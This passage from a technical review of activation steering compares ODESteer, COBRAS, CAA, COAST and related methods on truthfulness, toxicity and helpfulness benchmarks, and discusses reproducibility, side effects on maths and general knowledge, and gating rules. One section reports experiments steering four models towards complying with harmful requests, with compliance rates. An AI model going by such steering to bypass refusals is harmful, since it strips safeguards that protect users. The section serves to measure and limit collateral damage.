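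These results support choosing a vector for each input more strongly than they support changing it during generation. With only ten examples, the memory vector alone made 63.8 per cent of the family sentences formal, the global vector 50.3 and the blend 66.0. But all openings of a stored rewrite share the same vector, so the edit changes during generation only when DSEM retrieves different examples. With Gemma 2 9B, updating every 4 tokens made 96.4 per cent of the family sentences formal, compared with 97.2 per cent when updating every 32. Most single sentences are probably shorter than 32 tokens, so the model would have finished them before the first update. With Llama 2, more frequent updates worked better on sentences about music, and less frequent updates worked better on sentences about family.

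## What the benchmark comparisons show

Two sets of experiments provide most of the evidence for taking several small steps within one layer. In February 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested ODESteer against eight other methods. Five months later, Dalili and colleagues proposed COBRAS and reran most of the same methods, including ODESteer, on the same four models and three benchmarks. Both groups found that ODESteer makes models more truthful and less toxic than unsteered models, but they disagree about how much better it performs than a plain mean difference.

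### ODESteer's published lead

Zhao and colleagues used Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all base models without chat training. The eight baselines were RepE, ITI, CAA, MiMiC, Linear-AcT, Householder pseudo-rotation, RE-Control and TruthFlow. In this comparison, ITI means adding a linear probe's weights to the residual stream. Every method steered all new tokens at the layer where CAA had scored best on TruthfulQA. Every score is an average over three runs.

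The comparisons apply the methods at the same layer, so some are not tested under the conditions they were designed for. The original ITI edits selected attention heads, and Linear-AcT normally edits many layers.

ODESteer's published gains are 5.7 per cent on TruthfulQA, 2.5 per cent on UltraFeedback and 2.4 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts. These are percentage points, not relative improvements. They match ODESteer's score minus the best rival's score for each model, averaged over the four models. The table gives ODESteer's score first and the best rival's in brackets.

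| Model | True×Info | Win rate, % | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 42.2 (MiMiC 37.2) | 56.3 (CAA 52.8) | 0.188 (Householder 0.193) |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9 (Householder 50.4) | 56.1 (Linear-AcT 54.6) | 0.109 (Householder 0.127) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2 (Householder 57.0) | 58.2 (Linear-AcT 56.3) | 0.116 (Householder 0.155) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7 (TruthFlow 68.6) | 54.5 (RE-Control 51.5) | 0.121 (RE-Control 0.156) |
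| Average lead | 5.7 | 2.5 | 0.024 |

ODESteer came first in all 12 comparisons. The runner-up varied, so ODESteer's average lead over any single method is larger than its average lead over the runner-up. It beat CAA by an average of 8.9 points on True×Info. Toxicity scores alone understate ODESteer's advantage on Falcon, because Householder pseudo-rotation reached a toxicity of 0.193 but raised perplexity to 83.5, compared with 16.3 for ODESteer and 16.0 without steering.

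The helpfulness results are weaker. On Mistral and Llama, ODESteer's leads of 1.5 and 1.9 points are smaller than the spread between its own three runs (2.8 and 2.5). On Llama, TruthFlow also had a slightly higher average reward than ODESteer (−13.4 against −13.5), although its win rate was 3.2 points lower.

### The same methods in a rival's hands

Dalili and colleagues built on ODESteer's code. They kept five of its eight baselines, added Spherical Steering, and left out Householder pseudo-rotation, RE-Control and TruthFlow. The table shows True×Info scores from the ODESteer paper first and the COBRAS paper second.

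| Method | Falcon | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.0 / 29.1 | 39.3 / 36.9 | 45.0 / 43.0 | 65.9 / 64.8 |
| RepE | 24.4 / 28.7 | 41.3 / 36.1 | 39.5 / 43.9 | 65.3 / 65.3 |
| Probe weights (ITI) | 34.7 / 32.8 | 46.4 / 47.3 | 54.4 / 53.6 | 65.8 / 65.0 |
| CAA | 35.0 / 37.9 | 45.9 / 63.2 | 51.7 / 61.0 | 67.9 / 67.7 |
| MiMiC | 37.2 / 32.9 | 45.5 / 41.6 | 53.9 / 52.8 | 65.3 / 62.5 |
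| Linear-AcT | 35.1 / 40.0 | 46.0 / 42.7 | 52.4 / 51.0 | 68.1 / 67.0 |
| Householder pseudo-rotation | 36.0 / – | 50.4 / – | 57.0 / – | 65.6 / – |
| RE-Control | 31.7 / – | 40.0 / – | 47.0 / – | 65.7 / – |
| TruthFlow | 34.1 / – | 49.5 / – | 51.8 / – | 68.6 / – |
| Spherical Steering | – / 37.7 | – / 60.8 | – / 63.5 | – / 61.4 |
| ODESteer | 42.2 / 32.1 | 59.9 / 65.2 | 63.2 / 62.5 | 70.7 / 69.2 |
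| COBRAS | – / 40.3 | – / 66.4 | – / 68.1 | – / 69.7 |

ODESteer's lead over CAA fell from 14.0 points in the first paper to 2.0 in the second on Mistral, from 11.5 to 1.5 on Llama and from 2.7 to 1.5 on Qwen. In the second paper, the spread between runs for these two methods ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 points. On Falcon, ODESteer went from 7.2 points ahead of CAA to 5.8 points behind. RepE, which steers along a principal component, stayed close to the unsteered model or fell below it in both papers.

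COBRAS had the highest True×Info score on all four models. On Llama it led Spherical Steering by 4.6 points, which is more than the spread between runs. On the other three models it led the next method by 0.3 to 1.2 points, which is within that spread.

COBRAS also makes answers less informative. On Mistral, 85.2 per cent of its answers were true and 80.3 per cent were informative, compared with 73.9 and 91.1 per cent for ODESteer. No other method was less informative on that model. Dalili and colleagues describe COBRAS as largely preserving generation quality, which is hard to reconcile with about one answer in five being uninformative. A user who needs an answer every time might prefer ODESteer.

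### Strength explains most of the disagreement

The two teams tuned CAA differently. Zhao and colleagues report trying several strengths for ITI and RepE and keeping the best, but for the other methods, including CAA, they generally followed the settings in the original papers. Dalili and colleagues tried several strengths for CAA as well.

Results for other methods in the table provide a check on this explanation. Both groups tuned ITI, and its scores in the two papers differ by at most 2 points on all four models. Neither group describes tuning MiMiC, and its share of true answers agrees to within about a point on every model. The two setups therefore give similar results when the tuning is similar. CAA's scores changed far more between the papers on Mistral and Llama, in the way expected from stronger steering. On Mistral, its share of true answers rose from 49.0 to 74.7 per cent, while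 its share of informative answers fell from 93.8 to 88.2 per cent.

Even the second paper may not show CAA at its best. For CAA, Dalili and colleagues used the strength ranges from ODESteer, which scales its direction to length one, and added T = 1. They therefore tried 1 and 20 to 23 for Falcon, and 1 and 13 to 16 for Qwen, with nothing in between. They write CAA's update as T times the full mean difference, which needn't have length one, so there is no reason to expect its best strength to lie in those ranges. They searched more evenly for COBRAS, varying its T from 0.1 to 1.0. They ran Spherical Steering with the settings from its own paper, and it might also have gained from tuning.

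ODESteer's True×Info score on Falcon fell from 42.2 to 32.1 even though the second group tried the same range of T, and the drop remains unexplained. Linear-AcT's share of true answers on Falcon rose from 36.7 to 44.3 per cent. MiMiC's results hardly changed, which makes a difference in the Falcon setup that affected every method less likely.

### Two ways to compute True×Info

The papers also define True×Info differently. Zhao and colleagues multiply the share of true answers by the share of informative answers, while Dalili and colleagues count the answers that are both true and informative.

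Suppose a model answers ten questions, five truthfully and eight informatively. The product of the two rates is 40 per cent. If the two uninformative answers are both true, as a reply like "I have no comment" would be, then only three answers are both true and informative, and the score is 30 per cent. The second measure is better because it doesn't reward a model for being truthful on some questions and informative on others.

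For MiMiC on Falcon, True×Info fell from 37.2 in the first paper to 32.9 in the second, entirely because the formula changed. The answers were true 42.2 per cent of the time in the first paper and 43.3 per cent in the second, and informative about 88 per cent of the time in both.

CAA's improvement can't come from the change in scoring formula, because the second paper's formula gives lower scores. Multiplying that paper's averages instead would raise CAA to 65.9 on Mistral and 63.1 on Llama, even further above its original scores. ODESteer's lead over CAA would then be 1.4 points on Mistral, 0.9 on Llama and 1.1 on Qwen.

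The choice of formula changes one ranking. On Falcon, Spherical Steering gave true answers 62.9 per cent of the time and informative answers 71.6 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives it a score of 45.0, ahead of 42.5 for COBRAS. Counting only answers that are both true and informative puts COBRAS ahead, at 40.3 to 37.7.

### Helpfulness and toxicity

Tuning helped CAA much less on UltraFeedback. The table gives percentage win rates over the unsteered model, again with the ODESteer paper's results first.

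| Model | CAA | ODESteer | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 52.8 / 49.9 | 56.3 / 49.7 | – / 52.8 |
| Mistral | 53.4 / 53.7 | 56.1 / 54.8 | – / 57.1 |
| Llama | 53.8 / 50.9 | 58.2 / 56.3 | – / 59.7 |
| Qwen | 50.4 / 50.0 | 54.5 / 50.7 | – / 51.9 |

In the second paper, ODESteer's win rate fell on every model, and its average lead over CAA shrank from 3.7 points to 1.8. Most of the remaining lead came from Llama, the only model where ODESteer clearly beat CAA's tuned mean difference. It led there by 5.4 points, with a spread of about 0.9 for each method. On Falcon and Qwen, neither ODESteer nor CAA did noticeably better than no steering. COBRAS had the highest win rate on all four models, leading the next method by 1.2 to 3.4 points, but its spread between runs was 1.6 to 3.3 points.

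The helpfulness tests may have differed. Unsteered Llama's average reward was −15.1 in the first paper and −10.3 in the second, while unsteered Mistral's fell slightly, from −10.0 to −11.1. Zhao and colleagues name one version of the reward model in their text and link to another, so the two groups may have used different versions.

For toxicity, the next table gives the score with perplexity in brackets.

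| Model | Unsteered | CAA | ODESteer | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.257 (16.0) / 0.255 (15.4) | 0.244 (15.9) / 0.076 (75.6) | 0.188 (16.3) / 0.188 (15.7) | – / 0.138 (15.3) |
| Mistral | 0.215 (18.5) / 0.207 (18.5) | 0.190 (18.7) / 0.167 (18.9) | 0.109 (21.1) / 0.101 (21.1) | – / 0.096 (20.6) |
| Llama | 0.226 (19.1) / 0.218 (18.6) | 0.203 (18.6) / 0.152 (19.6) | 0.116 (21.0) / 0.124 (19.8) | – / 0.107 (20.1) |
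| Qwen | 0.194 (21.8) / 0.194 (22.2) | 0.185 (21.6) / 0.119 (28.2) | 0.121 (22.7) / 0.170 (22.3) | – / 0.114 (23.8) |

ODESteer's toxicity scores are its most reproducible results. They agree to within 0.008 between the two papers on three models, including Falcon, where its truthfulness score didn't reproduce at all. ODESteer was also clearly less toxic than tuned CAA on Mistral (0.101 against 0.167) and Llama (0.124 against 0.152). Its text was somewhat less fluent than CAA's on Mistral and about as fluent on Llama. This is probably the best evidence in either paper that ODESteer's direction adds something, although CAA's low perplexity on those two models suggests that it could have been applied more strongly.

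CAA's toxicity of 0.076 on Falcon is the lowest in the table, but its perplexity was about five times that of the unsteered model. Its text was also more repetitive, with the share of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.946 to 0.852. Dalili and colleagues kept the best result among the strengths they tried for each task. If "best" meant lowest toxicity, this procedure would favour settings that badly degrade the text. They tried no strengths between 1 and 20 on Falcon, so they had no moderate setting to choose for CAA.

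COBRAS had the lowest toxicity on the other three models. Its lead over the next method was 0.003 on Mistral, 0.016 on Llama and 0.005 on Qwen.

### How much comes from the direction and how much from the steps

Zhao and colleagues came close to separating the two by comparing steering along a linear probe's weights, taking one large step along ODESteer's initial gradient, and taking the full ten steps. The table gives the scores in that order.

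| Model | True×Info | Win rate, % | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 34.7 → 40.8 → 42.2 | 50.5 → 54.0 → 56.3 | 0.243 → 0.199 → 0.188 |
| Mistral | 46.4 → 58.1 → 59.9 | 51.8 → 54.1 → 56.1 | 0.165 → 0.113 → 0.109 |
| Llama | 54.4 → 62.1 → 63.2 | 51.0 → 56.6 → 58.2 | 0.185 → 0.123 → 0.116 |

Changing the direction accounts for most of the improvement. On True×Info, it added 6.1 to 11.7 points, while the nine extra steps added 1.1 to 1.8. The extra steps contributed about 14 per cent of the gain in truthfulness, 12 per cent of the fall in toxicity and about a third of the gain in win rate. One-step ODESteer also beat all eight other methods on True×Info for all three models, so ODESteer's lead in its own paper didn't depend on taking several steps.

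The benefit of extra steps is small but probably real. Ten steps beat one in all nine comparisons, and the gains in True×Info are 1.3 to 2.5 times the larger of the two spreads. The helpfulness gains are all smaller than the spread between runs, so none is convincing on its own.

But the extra steps may help for a reason other than the one Zhao and colleagues give, that more steps follow the curved path more accurately. One step at the same T also stretches the activation more, as an earlier section explained. Zhao and colleagues don't describe tuning T separately for the one-step version, so it may have run at a strength better suited to ten steps than to one.

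A more accurate solver, Runge–Kutta, raised True×Info only slightly, from 42.2 to 42.8 on Falcon, from 59.9 to 60.2 on Mistral and from 63.2 to 63.3 on Llama. As the number of Euler steps increased from 1 to 20 at a fixed T, scores rose slightly at first and then levelled off.

### Is the better direction better because it is nonlinear?

The jump from the probe to one-step ODESteer looks like evidence for a nonlinear log-density ratio. However, the probe is a weak example of a linear method. In the rerun by Dalili and colleagues, tuned CAA uses a single fixed vector, yet it makes up most of the same gap:

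| Model | Probe weights | Tuned CAA | ODESteer | Share of the gap closed by CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 47.3 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 89% |
| Llama | 53.6 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 83% |
| Qwen | 65.0 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 64% |

On Falcon, CAA overtakes ODESteer. Much of the improvement that seemed to come from nonlinear features in the first experiment could therefore come from replacing a poor linear direction with a better one. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that steering along a mean difference changes a model's output more than steering the same distance along probe weights.

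ODESteer also scales activations to length one before fitting its classifier, unlike ITI's probe, so even the comparison with ITI changes more than one thing. A cleaner experiment would compare a single ODESteer step with a mean difference of the same length, and with a linear probe fitted to scaled activations, over a full range of strengths. Neither group ran this experiment, and without it the truthfulness results give little support for the nonlinear field. The toxicity results and the helpfulness result on Llama give somewhat more.

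### Steps in COBRAS

Dalili and colleagues varied the number of steps in COBRAS at T = 0.65. The table gives True×Info.

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 37.3 | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| Mistral | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 68.5 |

Going from one step to ten adds 1.5 points on Falcon, 0.4 on Mistral and 3.9 on Llama. The Mistral gain is far smaller than the spread between runs, which was 1.8 points with one step. Two steps gave the best result on Falcon.

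The Llama gain is the largest benefit of extra steps in either paper, but its size is uncertain. The one-step runs had a spread of 2.4 points, and a separate experiment with apparently the same ten-step settings scored 67.6 instead of 68.5, which would reduce the gain to 3.0 points. Those two scores are each averages of three runs and still differ by nearly a point, so the many smaller gaps in these tables may not reflect real differences.

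On Falcon and Mistral, using more steps produced fewer true answers but more informative ones. On Falcon, 55.9 per cent of answers were true with ten steps, against 60.5 per cent with one, while 80.4 per cent were informative, against 73.7. This may be partly the effect of slightly weaker steering, because when the path curves, ten steps of the same total length leave the activation closer to its starting point. On Llama, the share of informative answers rose from 77.2 to 81.8 per cent, while the share of true ones hardly changed.

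### Adapting the strength

COBRAS's alignment coefficient, which weakens steering when an activation already points towards the wanted behaviour, has a larger effect. When Dalili and colleagues removed it in a test on Llama with the gate switched on, True×Info fell from 63.6 to 34.3. The answers were true slightly more often, but the share that were informative fell from 88.2 to 52.1 per cent.

Some of that loss comes from steering harder, since every activation turns further without the coefficient. When the test was repeated with a lower T that restored the original average step length, True×Info recovered to 50.4. The remaining loss of 13 points is much larger than the spread between runs, which is about 1 point. In the same set of tests, replacing spherical geometry with ordinary distances lowered the score by 2.1 points.

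Even the 13 points may overstate the value of adapting the strength, because a constant step that matches the average isn't necessarily the best constant step. Another of their experiments varied κ, which controls how sharply the coefficient responds to alignment. At κ = 0, the coefficient is one half for every activation, so the strength no longer depends on alignment.

| κ | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
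|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no dependence on alignment) | 60.5 | 59.5 | 71.2 |
| 10 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| 20 (default) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 68.4 |
| 40 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| 80 | 66.5 | 63.1 | 67.4 |

On Llama, setting κ = 0 lowers the score by 6.6 points relative to the default. This is equivalent to using no coefficient and a T of 0.3, about half the T in the matched test. These runs had the gate off, so the two drops aren't exactly comparable. A lower constant strength thus did much better, and the best constant setting might do better still, since Dalili and colleagues didn't retune T for κ = 0.

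On Qwen, the score fell steadily as the alignment coefficient κ rose. The constant setting reached 71.2, above the 69.7 that COBRAS scored in the main comparison. Adapting the strength therefore seems to add several points on two models but lower the score on a third.

The best steering strength, T, also varied. For truthfulness, it was about 0.6 on Llama, 0.7 on Mistral and 0.4 on Qwen. On UltraFeedback, Llama again did best at a moderate T, but win rates on Mistral and Qwen fell as T rose. A strength tuned on one task can be wrong for another, even in the same model.

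### A test by a group with no method of its own

The third large comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), presents an evaluation suite but doesn't propose a steering method. It tests 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These include prompting, fine-tuning, the mean difference, probe weights, Spherical Steering, ODESteer and a one-step version of ODESteer. The suite lists COBRAS but doesn't test it.

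The task is to make a model work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. The benchmark covers 500 concepts, each with 72 pairs of contrasting responses written by another language model. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expresses the concept and, separately, on how fluent it is. For each method, Yang and colleagues chose the steering strength with the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency.

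The table shows changes relative to the unsteered model on 50 of the concepts, with English prompts. Each cell gives the result for the 2B model first, then the 9B model.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| ODESteer, ten steps | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.18 |
| ODESteer, one step | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.33 / 0.35 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.07 |
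| Probe weights | 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.16 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.14 |
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.08 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.41 | 0.07 / 0.10 |

ODESteer barely outperformed a random direction, and the mean difference gained roughly eight to ten times as much. The strengths tested ranged widely, from 5 to 500 on the smaller model, so a lack of strong settings is unlikely to explain ODESteer's small gain.

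A shortage of data is a more plausible explanation. ODESteer fits 8,000 features, but here it had only 144 examples per concept, compared with about 3,000 examples for TruthfulQA and 10,000 pairs for UltraFeedback. An average needs far fewer examples than a nonlinear classifier. The tasks are also very different, since adding a topic to an answer may need a less subtle change than making it true. These results count against treating ODESteer as a general replacement for the mean difference, but they don't refute its scores on truthfulness or toxicity.

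The benchmark comparisons show no benefit from extra steps. The one-step version, run at a higher chosen strength, expressed the concepts more strongly than the ten-step version but lost about twice as much fluency. One step raised the combined score by 0.034 on the small model and 0.053 on the larger one, compared with 0.031 and 0.037 for ten steps.

A-PSR, the strongest steering method in the table, learns its direction by training the steered model to imitate a prompted one. It also adapts the steering strength to each activation and edits every layer. The model expressed the concepts more strongly when steered with A-PSR than when given prompts written for them, but Yang and colleagues found that no steering method beat prompting on the target without causing more side effects.

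### Small models and automatic judges

All of these experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. In its own paper, ODESteer improved True×Info least on Qwen, which had the highest unsteered score, at 65.9. Qwen gained 4.8 points, while the other three models gained between 13.2 and 20.6. In the COBRAS paper, however, the smallest gain was 3.0 points on Falcon, which had the lowest unsteered score, compared with 4.4 on Qwen. These results don't settle whether steering improves stronger models less. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Dalili and colleagues report a baseline that only prompts the model to be truthful, which is a serious omission given how well prompting did in the evaluation suite.

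Automatic judges produced every on-target score. In an earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about the same as one person's ratings with another's (0.57). Averaging scores over many answers reduces random disagreement, but it can't correct a judge's consistent bias.

TruthfulQA's judges label a whole answer true or false, which can be difficult when an answer is partly right. In one published sample, the question was where on Earth the sun never shines. Mistral with COBRAS answered that the sun shines everywhere, which agrees with the reference answers, and then added that "the sun always shines on the entire surface of the Earth", which is false.

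The spreads between runs also don't measure how much a score would change with different questions, because every run uses the same 817. For a True×Info score near 60, this adds an uncertainty of about 1.7 points. The uncertainty is smaller when two methods are compared on the same questions, but many of the gaps between methods here are also below 1.7 points.

A method's rank depends heavily on who tested it. ODESteer came first on True×Info for all four models in its own paper. In the COBRAS paper, it came second on two models, third on one and seventh out of eight on Falcon. In the evaluation suite, it scored close to the random control. The group that designed COBRAS produced all of its scores.

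## Damage to other tasks and rules for when not to steer

Steering a model towards true answers can severely damage its arithmetic. Dalili and colleagues computed steering directions from TruthfulQA and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the steered model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics word problems, using the same steering strengths they had used for truthfulness.

| Method | Mathematics (GSM8K), % | General knowledge (MMLU), % |
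|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| CAA | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| ODESteer | 20.4 | 60.4 |
| Spherical Steering | 1.0 | 45.5 |
| COBRAS, no gate | 1.3 | 48.5 |

General knowledge, measured by MMLU, declined much less. Guessing scores 25 per cent on that test. CAA removed about 5 per cent of the model's margin above that score, COBRAS 36 per cent and Spherical Steering 44 per cent.

Steering may reduce accuracy more on mathematics because a solution takes several steps and one mistake spoils the answer. Errors have less chance to accumulate in a multiple-choice question. If a typical mathematics problem took six steps, lowering the accuracy of each step from 89 to 74 per cent would cut the share of problems solved from about 50 to 16 per cent.

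Zhao and colleagues had already tested whether ODESteer harms other abilities and found little loss, with MMLU accuracy falling from 61.8 to 60.9 per cent. The later experiment also showed little loss on MMLU, but ODESteer cut Llama's accuracy by more than half on mathematics, which Zhao and colleagues had not tested.

The damage varies between models. On Mistral, several methods substantially lowered both MMLU and GSM8K scores, while on Qwen, ODESteer did about as little harm as COBRAS. However, only COBRAS ran with a gate that weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts, so we can't conclude from these comparisons that its direction does less damage.

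### Why a direction for one task disturbs another

Suppose the model represents another feature, such as whether a number is a running total, along a unit vector f. Adding T·d to an activation changes its component along f by T times the dot product of f and d, which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. With T = 5 and a dot product of 0.1, the component shifts by 0.5 on every token, even when the prompt has nothing to do with truthfulness.

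Yang and colleagues found evidence of this kind of overlap in their evaluation suite. Weakly steering Gemma 2 2B towards some concepts slightly improved its MMLU score, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Reversing the direction shouldn't matter if weak steering acted only as noise.

The steering strength is also wrong for the new task. At T = 0.65, COBRAS rotates even an activation that is perpendicular to the mean difference by 29 degrees, which moves it by half its length. That may be reasonable when the model is answering a question about a common misconception, but there is no reason to do it when the model is solving an arithmetic problem.

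### Collateral damage

In May 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turned this overlap into a quantity that a steering rule can minimise. (This is a different group from the one that proposed PID Steering.) They define collateral damage as the average squared change in the features that steering was not meant to touch. If δ is the displacement of the activation, the damage is

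$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f \cdot \delta)^2\big] = \delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[f f^\top\big]$$

where the average runs over all the other features f.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the method estimates Σ from the model's activations on ordinary web text. At each point where it steers, it scales 100,000 activations to length one and averages $aa^\top$ over them. The resulting second-moment matrix is large in directions that appear often or strongly in the activations, and it also records which features tend to occur together. A sparse autoencoder would give an explicit list of features, but a separate one would have to be trained for each layer, and simply summing over its features would ignore how they occur together.

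The effect of the weighting is easiest to see without any condition on the activation's length. Suppose we want to raise the activation's position along d by a fixed amount c with as little damage as possible. Setting the derivative of $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta - \lambda(d\cdot\delta - c)$ to zero gives $2\Sigma\delta = \lambda d$, and therefore

$$\delta = c\,\frac{\Sigma^{-1} d}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}$$

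If pushes of the same size did equal damage in every direction, the corrected push would be a plain push along d. Suppose instead that d = (1, 0), c = 1, and Σ has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The plain push (1, 0) does damage of 1. The corrected push (1, −0.8) does damage of only 0.36, because lowering the second number offsets most of the effect on features that use both numbers together.

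The published method, COAST, also preserves the activation's length. It treats the activation a and the direction d as having length one and looks for the least damaging x with length one and $d \cdot x = \alpha$, where α is the alignment the experimenter wants. It starts by rotating a straight towards d until the alignment is right:

$$x_0 = \alpha d + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\frac{a - (d\cdot a)\,d}{\|a - (d\cdot a)\,d\|}$$

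This is ordinary spherical rotation, known as Slerp, and it is the best answer when Σ treats all directions alike. Otherwise COAST computes the gradient of the damage, $g = 2\Sigma(x_0 - a)$, and removes the parts that would change the length or the alignment. What remains, with its sign reversed, is the direction of the correction:

$$\xi = -g + (x_0\cdot g)\,x_0 + \frac{p\cdot g}{1-\alpha^2}\,p, \qquad p = d - \alpha x_0$$

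COAST then moves x along a circle in this direction, so the alignment stays exactly at α. Nguyen and colleagues prove that following the correction continuously leads to the global minimum, but in their experiments they take one step.

### Does the weighting help?

COAST's theory assumes that movement along heavily used directions does the most harm, because many features lie there. This assumption is open to doubt. If the main danger is that an activation leaves its usual region, movement along little-used directions does the most harm. The corrected push in the example points the same way as the density-ratio gradient in the earlier example with correlated numbers. From that earlier example's negative mean, the plain push lands on the peak of the positive density, while the corrected push lands where the density is 41 per cent of its peak.

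Nguyen and colleagues support their measure of collateral damage by showing that higher damage went with lower accuracy on Qwen2.5 14B, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But they varied the damage by changing the steering strength. Almost any measure of distance rises with strength, so an unweighted one might have correlated just as well.

A comparison with Slerp tests the weighting directly. The experiments steered four models towards complying with harmful requests and tested them on 100 questions from each of the six benchmarks, including GSM8K. Each cell shows the Slerp result followed by the COAST result, both averaged over the whole range of strengths.

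| Model | Harmful compliance, % | Accuracy on six benchmarks, % | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 → 52.1 | 66.0 → 65.7 | 67.7 → 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 → 54.8 | 60.1 → 60.4 | 60.3 → 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 → 6.9 | 71.4 → 71.4 | 61.7 → 62.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 → 19.5 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 83.4 → 85.2 |

The overall differences are tiny and don't all favour COAST. The mathematics results are the most encouraging because scores improved on all four models, though by at most 2.3 points and on only 100 questions.

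COAST's lead over activation addition was much larger, with accuracy up to 20 per cent higher at the same rate of harmful compliance. Little of that lead can come from the weighting, since Slerp performs about as well without it. Some may come from a rule that COAST and Slerp share. Both multiply the target alignment α by the size of the activation's existing alignment with d, so an activation at right angles to d does not change, and one whose cosine with d is 0.1 turns by less than 12 degrees. Steering is therefore weak on activations that have little to do with the target. COAST slowed generation by 0.9 to 4.0 per cent.

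### The support gate

A gate checks whether the prompt resembles the contrastive data at all, and withholds the edit if it does not. The rules described so far weaken the edit instead, mostly by checking whether an activation already looks like the wanted behaviour, as COBRAS's alignment coefficient does. Llama's score on GSM8K fell to 1.3 per cent even with that coefficient active.

Dalili and colleagues built their support gate from the bridge that COBRAS fits between the negative and positive examples. It takes the activation x at the last token of the prompt and computes

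$$u(x) = -\log\Big[\sum_j \hat\varphi_j\, K(x, h_j^-)\;\cdot\;\sum_i \hat\psi_i\, K(x, h_i^+)\Big]$$

where K shrinks with distance and the weights $\hat\varphi_j$ and $\hat\psi_i$ are the bridge's potentials. The two sums are large when x is close to negative and positive examples respectively. A high u therefore means that the data offer little support for steering this prompt.

The bridge probably contributes little to this score. In the published settings, the score weights distances 256 times as heavily as the bridge's reference weights do. As the kernel narrows, u approaches a multiple of the squared distance to the nearest negative example plus the squared distance to the nearest positive one, and the potentials stop affecting it.

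The raw score u has no natural scale, so the gate calibrates it against a set of reference prompts from TruthfulQA. The calibrated score r(x) is the fraction of reference prompts with a lower u than the new prompt. If r(x) is 0.9, the new prompt has less support than 90% of the reference prompts. The calibration uses no mathematics or general-knowledge prompts.

Finally, a coverage setting p turns this percentile into a multiplier for the steering strength:

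$$g(x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1 - r(x)}{1 - p}\right\}$$

With p = 0.7, a prompt at the 50th percentile gets full steering, one at the 85th gets half, and one with less support than every reference prompt gets none. COBRAS computes g once per prompt and reuses it for every token of the answer. Some truthfulness prompts also get less than full steering, because 30 per cent of the reference prompts lie above the 70th percentile. The average multiplier on TruthfulQA is about 0.85.

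Raising the coverage steers more prompts at full strength. The table shows the effect on Llama. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and the model scores a point when it ranks an accepted answer above a wrong one.

| Coverage p | True×Info | GSM8K, % | Natural Questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | 48.7 | 67.1 |
| 0.6 | 62.1 | 49.7 | 66.9 |
| 0.7 | 63.6 | 49.5 | 65.6 |
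| 0.8 | 65.4 | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| 0.9 | 66.3 | 43.6 | 60.3 |

At a coverage of 0.7, Llama keeps about 20 of the roughly 25 points that ungated steering adds to True×Info and loses nothing on mathematics. Steering does lower its score on Natural Questions, which also tests factual answers, so directions that make Llama more truthful about misconceptions make it slightly worse at recognising ordinary facts.

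Performance on outside tasks was easier to preserve in the other models. Mistral's GSM8K score stayed at its unsteered level at every coverage level, and its True×Info score rose from 59.2 to 64.5 as p increased from 0.6 to 0.9. Gated steering left Qwen's scores on all four outside tests unchanged to the last reported decimal.

The choice of geometry affects the gate more than the steering. When Dalili and colleagues replaced angles with ordinary distances throughout and recalibrated at the same coverage, True×Info on Llama fell by only 2.1 points, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.5 to 15.1 per cent. The gate no longer flagged many mathematics prompts as unfamiliar.

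### A nearest-neighbour gate for any method

The support gate needs a fitted bridge, which CAA and ODESteer don't have. Dalili and colleagues also propose a simpler gate that works with any steering method. It measures the distance ρ from the prompt's activation to its 32nd-nearest negative example. To set a reference radius, it measures the same distance for every negative example among the others and takes the 0.98 quantile, the value that 98 per cent of them fall below. The multiplier is

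$$g = \frac{1}{1 + (\rho/\rho_{\text{ref}})^{200}}$$

and the final activation is $a + g\,(\tilde a - a)$, where $\tilde a$ is whatever the steering method produced.

The exponent of 200 makes this almost an on/off switch. A prompt at the reference radius gets half of the steering (g = 0.5), but moving 1 per cent closer raises that to 88 per cent, and moving 1 per cent further away lowers it to 12 per cent.

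With this gate, all four methods brought Llama back to between 47 and 50 per cent on GSM8K and to its unsteered score of 61.6 on MMLU.

| Method | True×Info, ungated | True×Info, gated | GSM8K, gated, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 61.0 | 58.6 | 48.9 |
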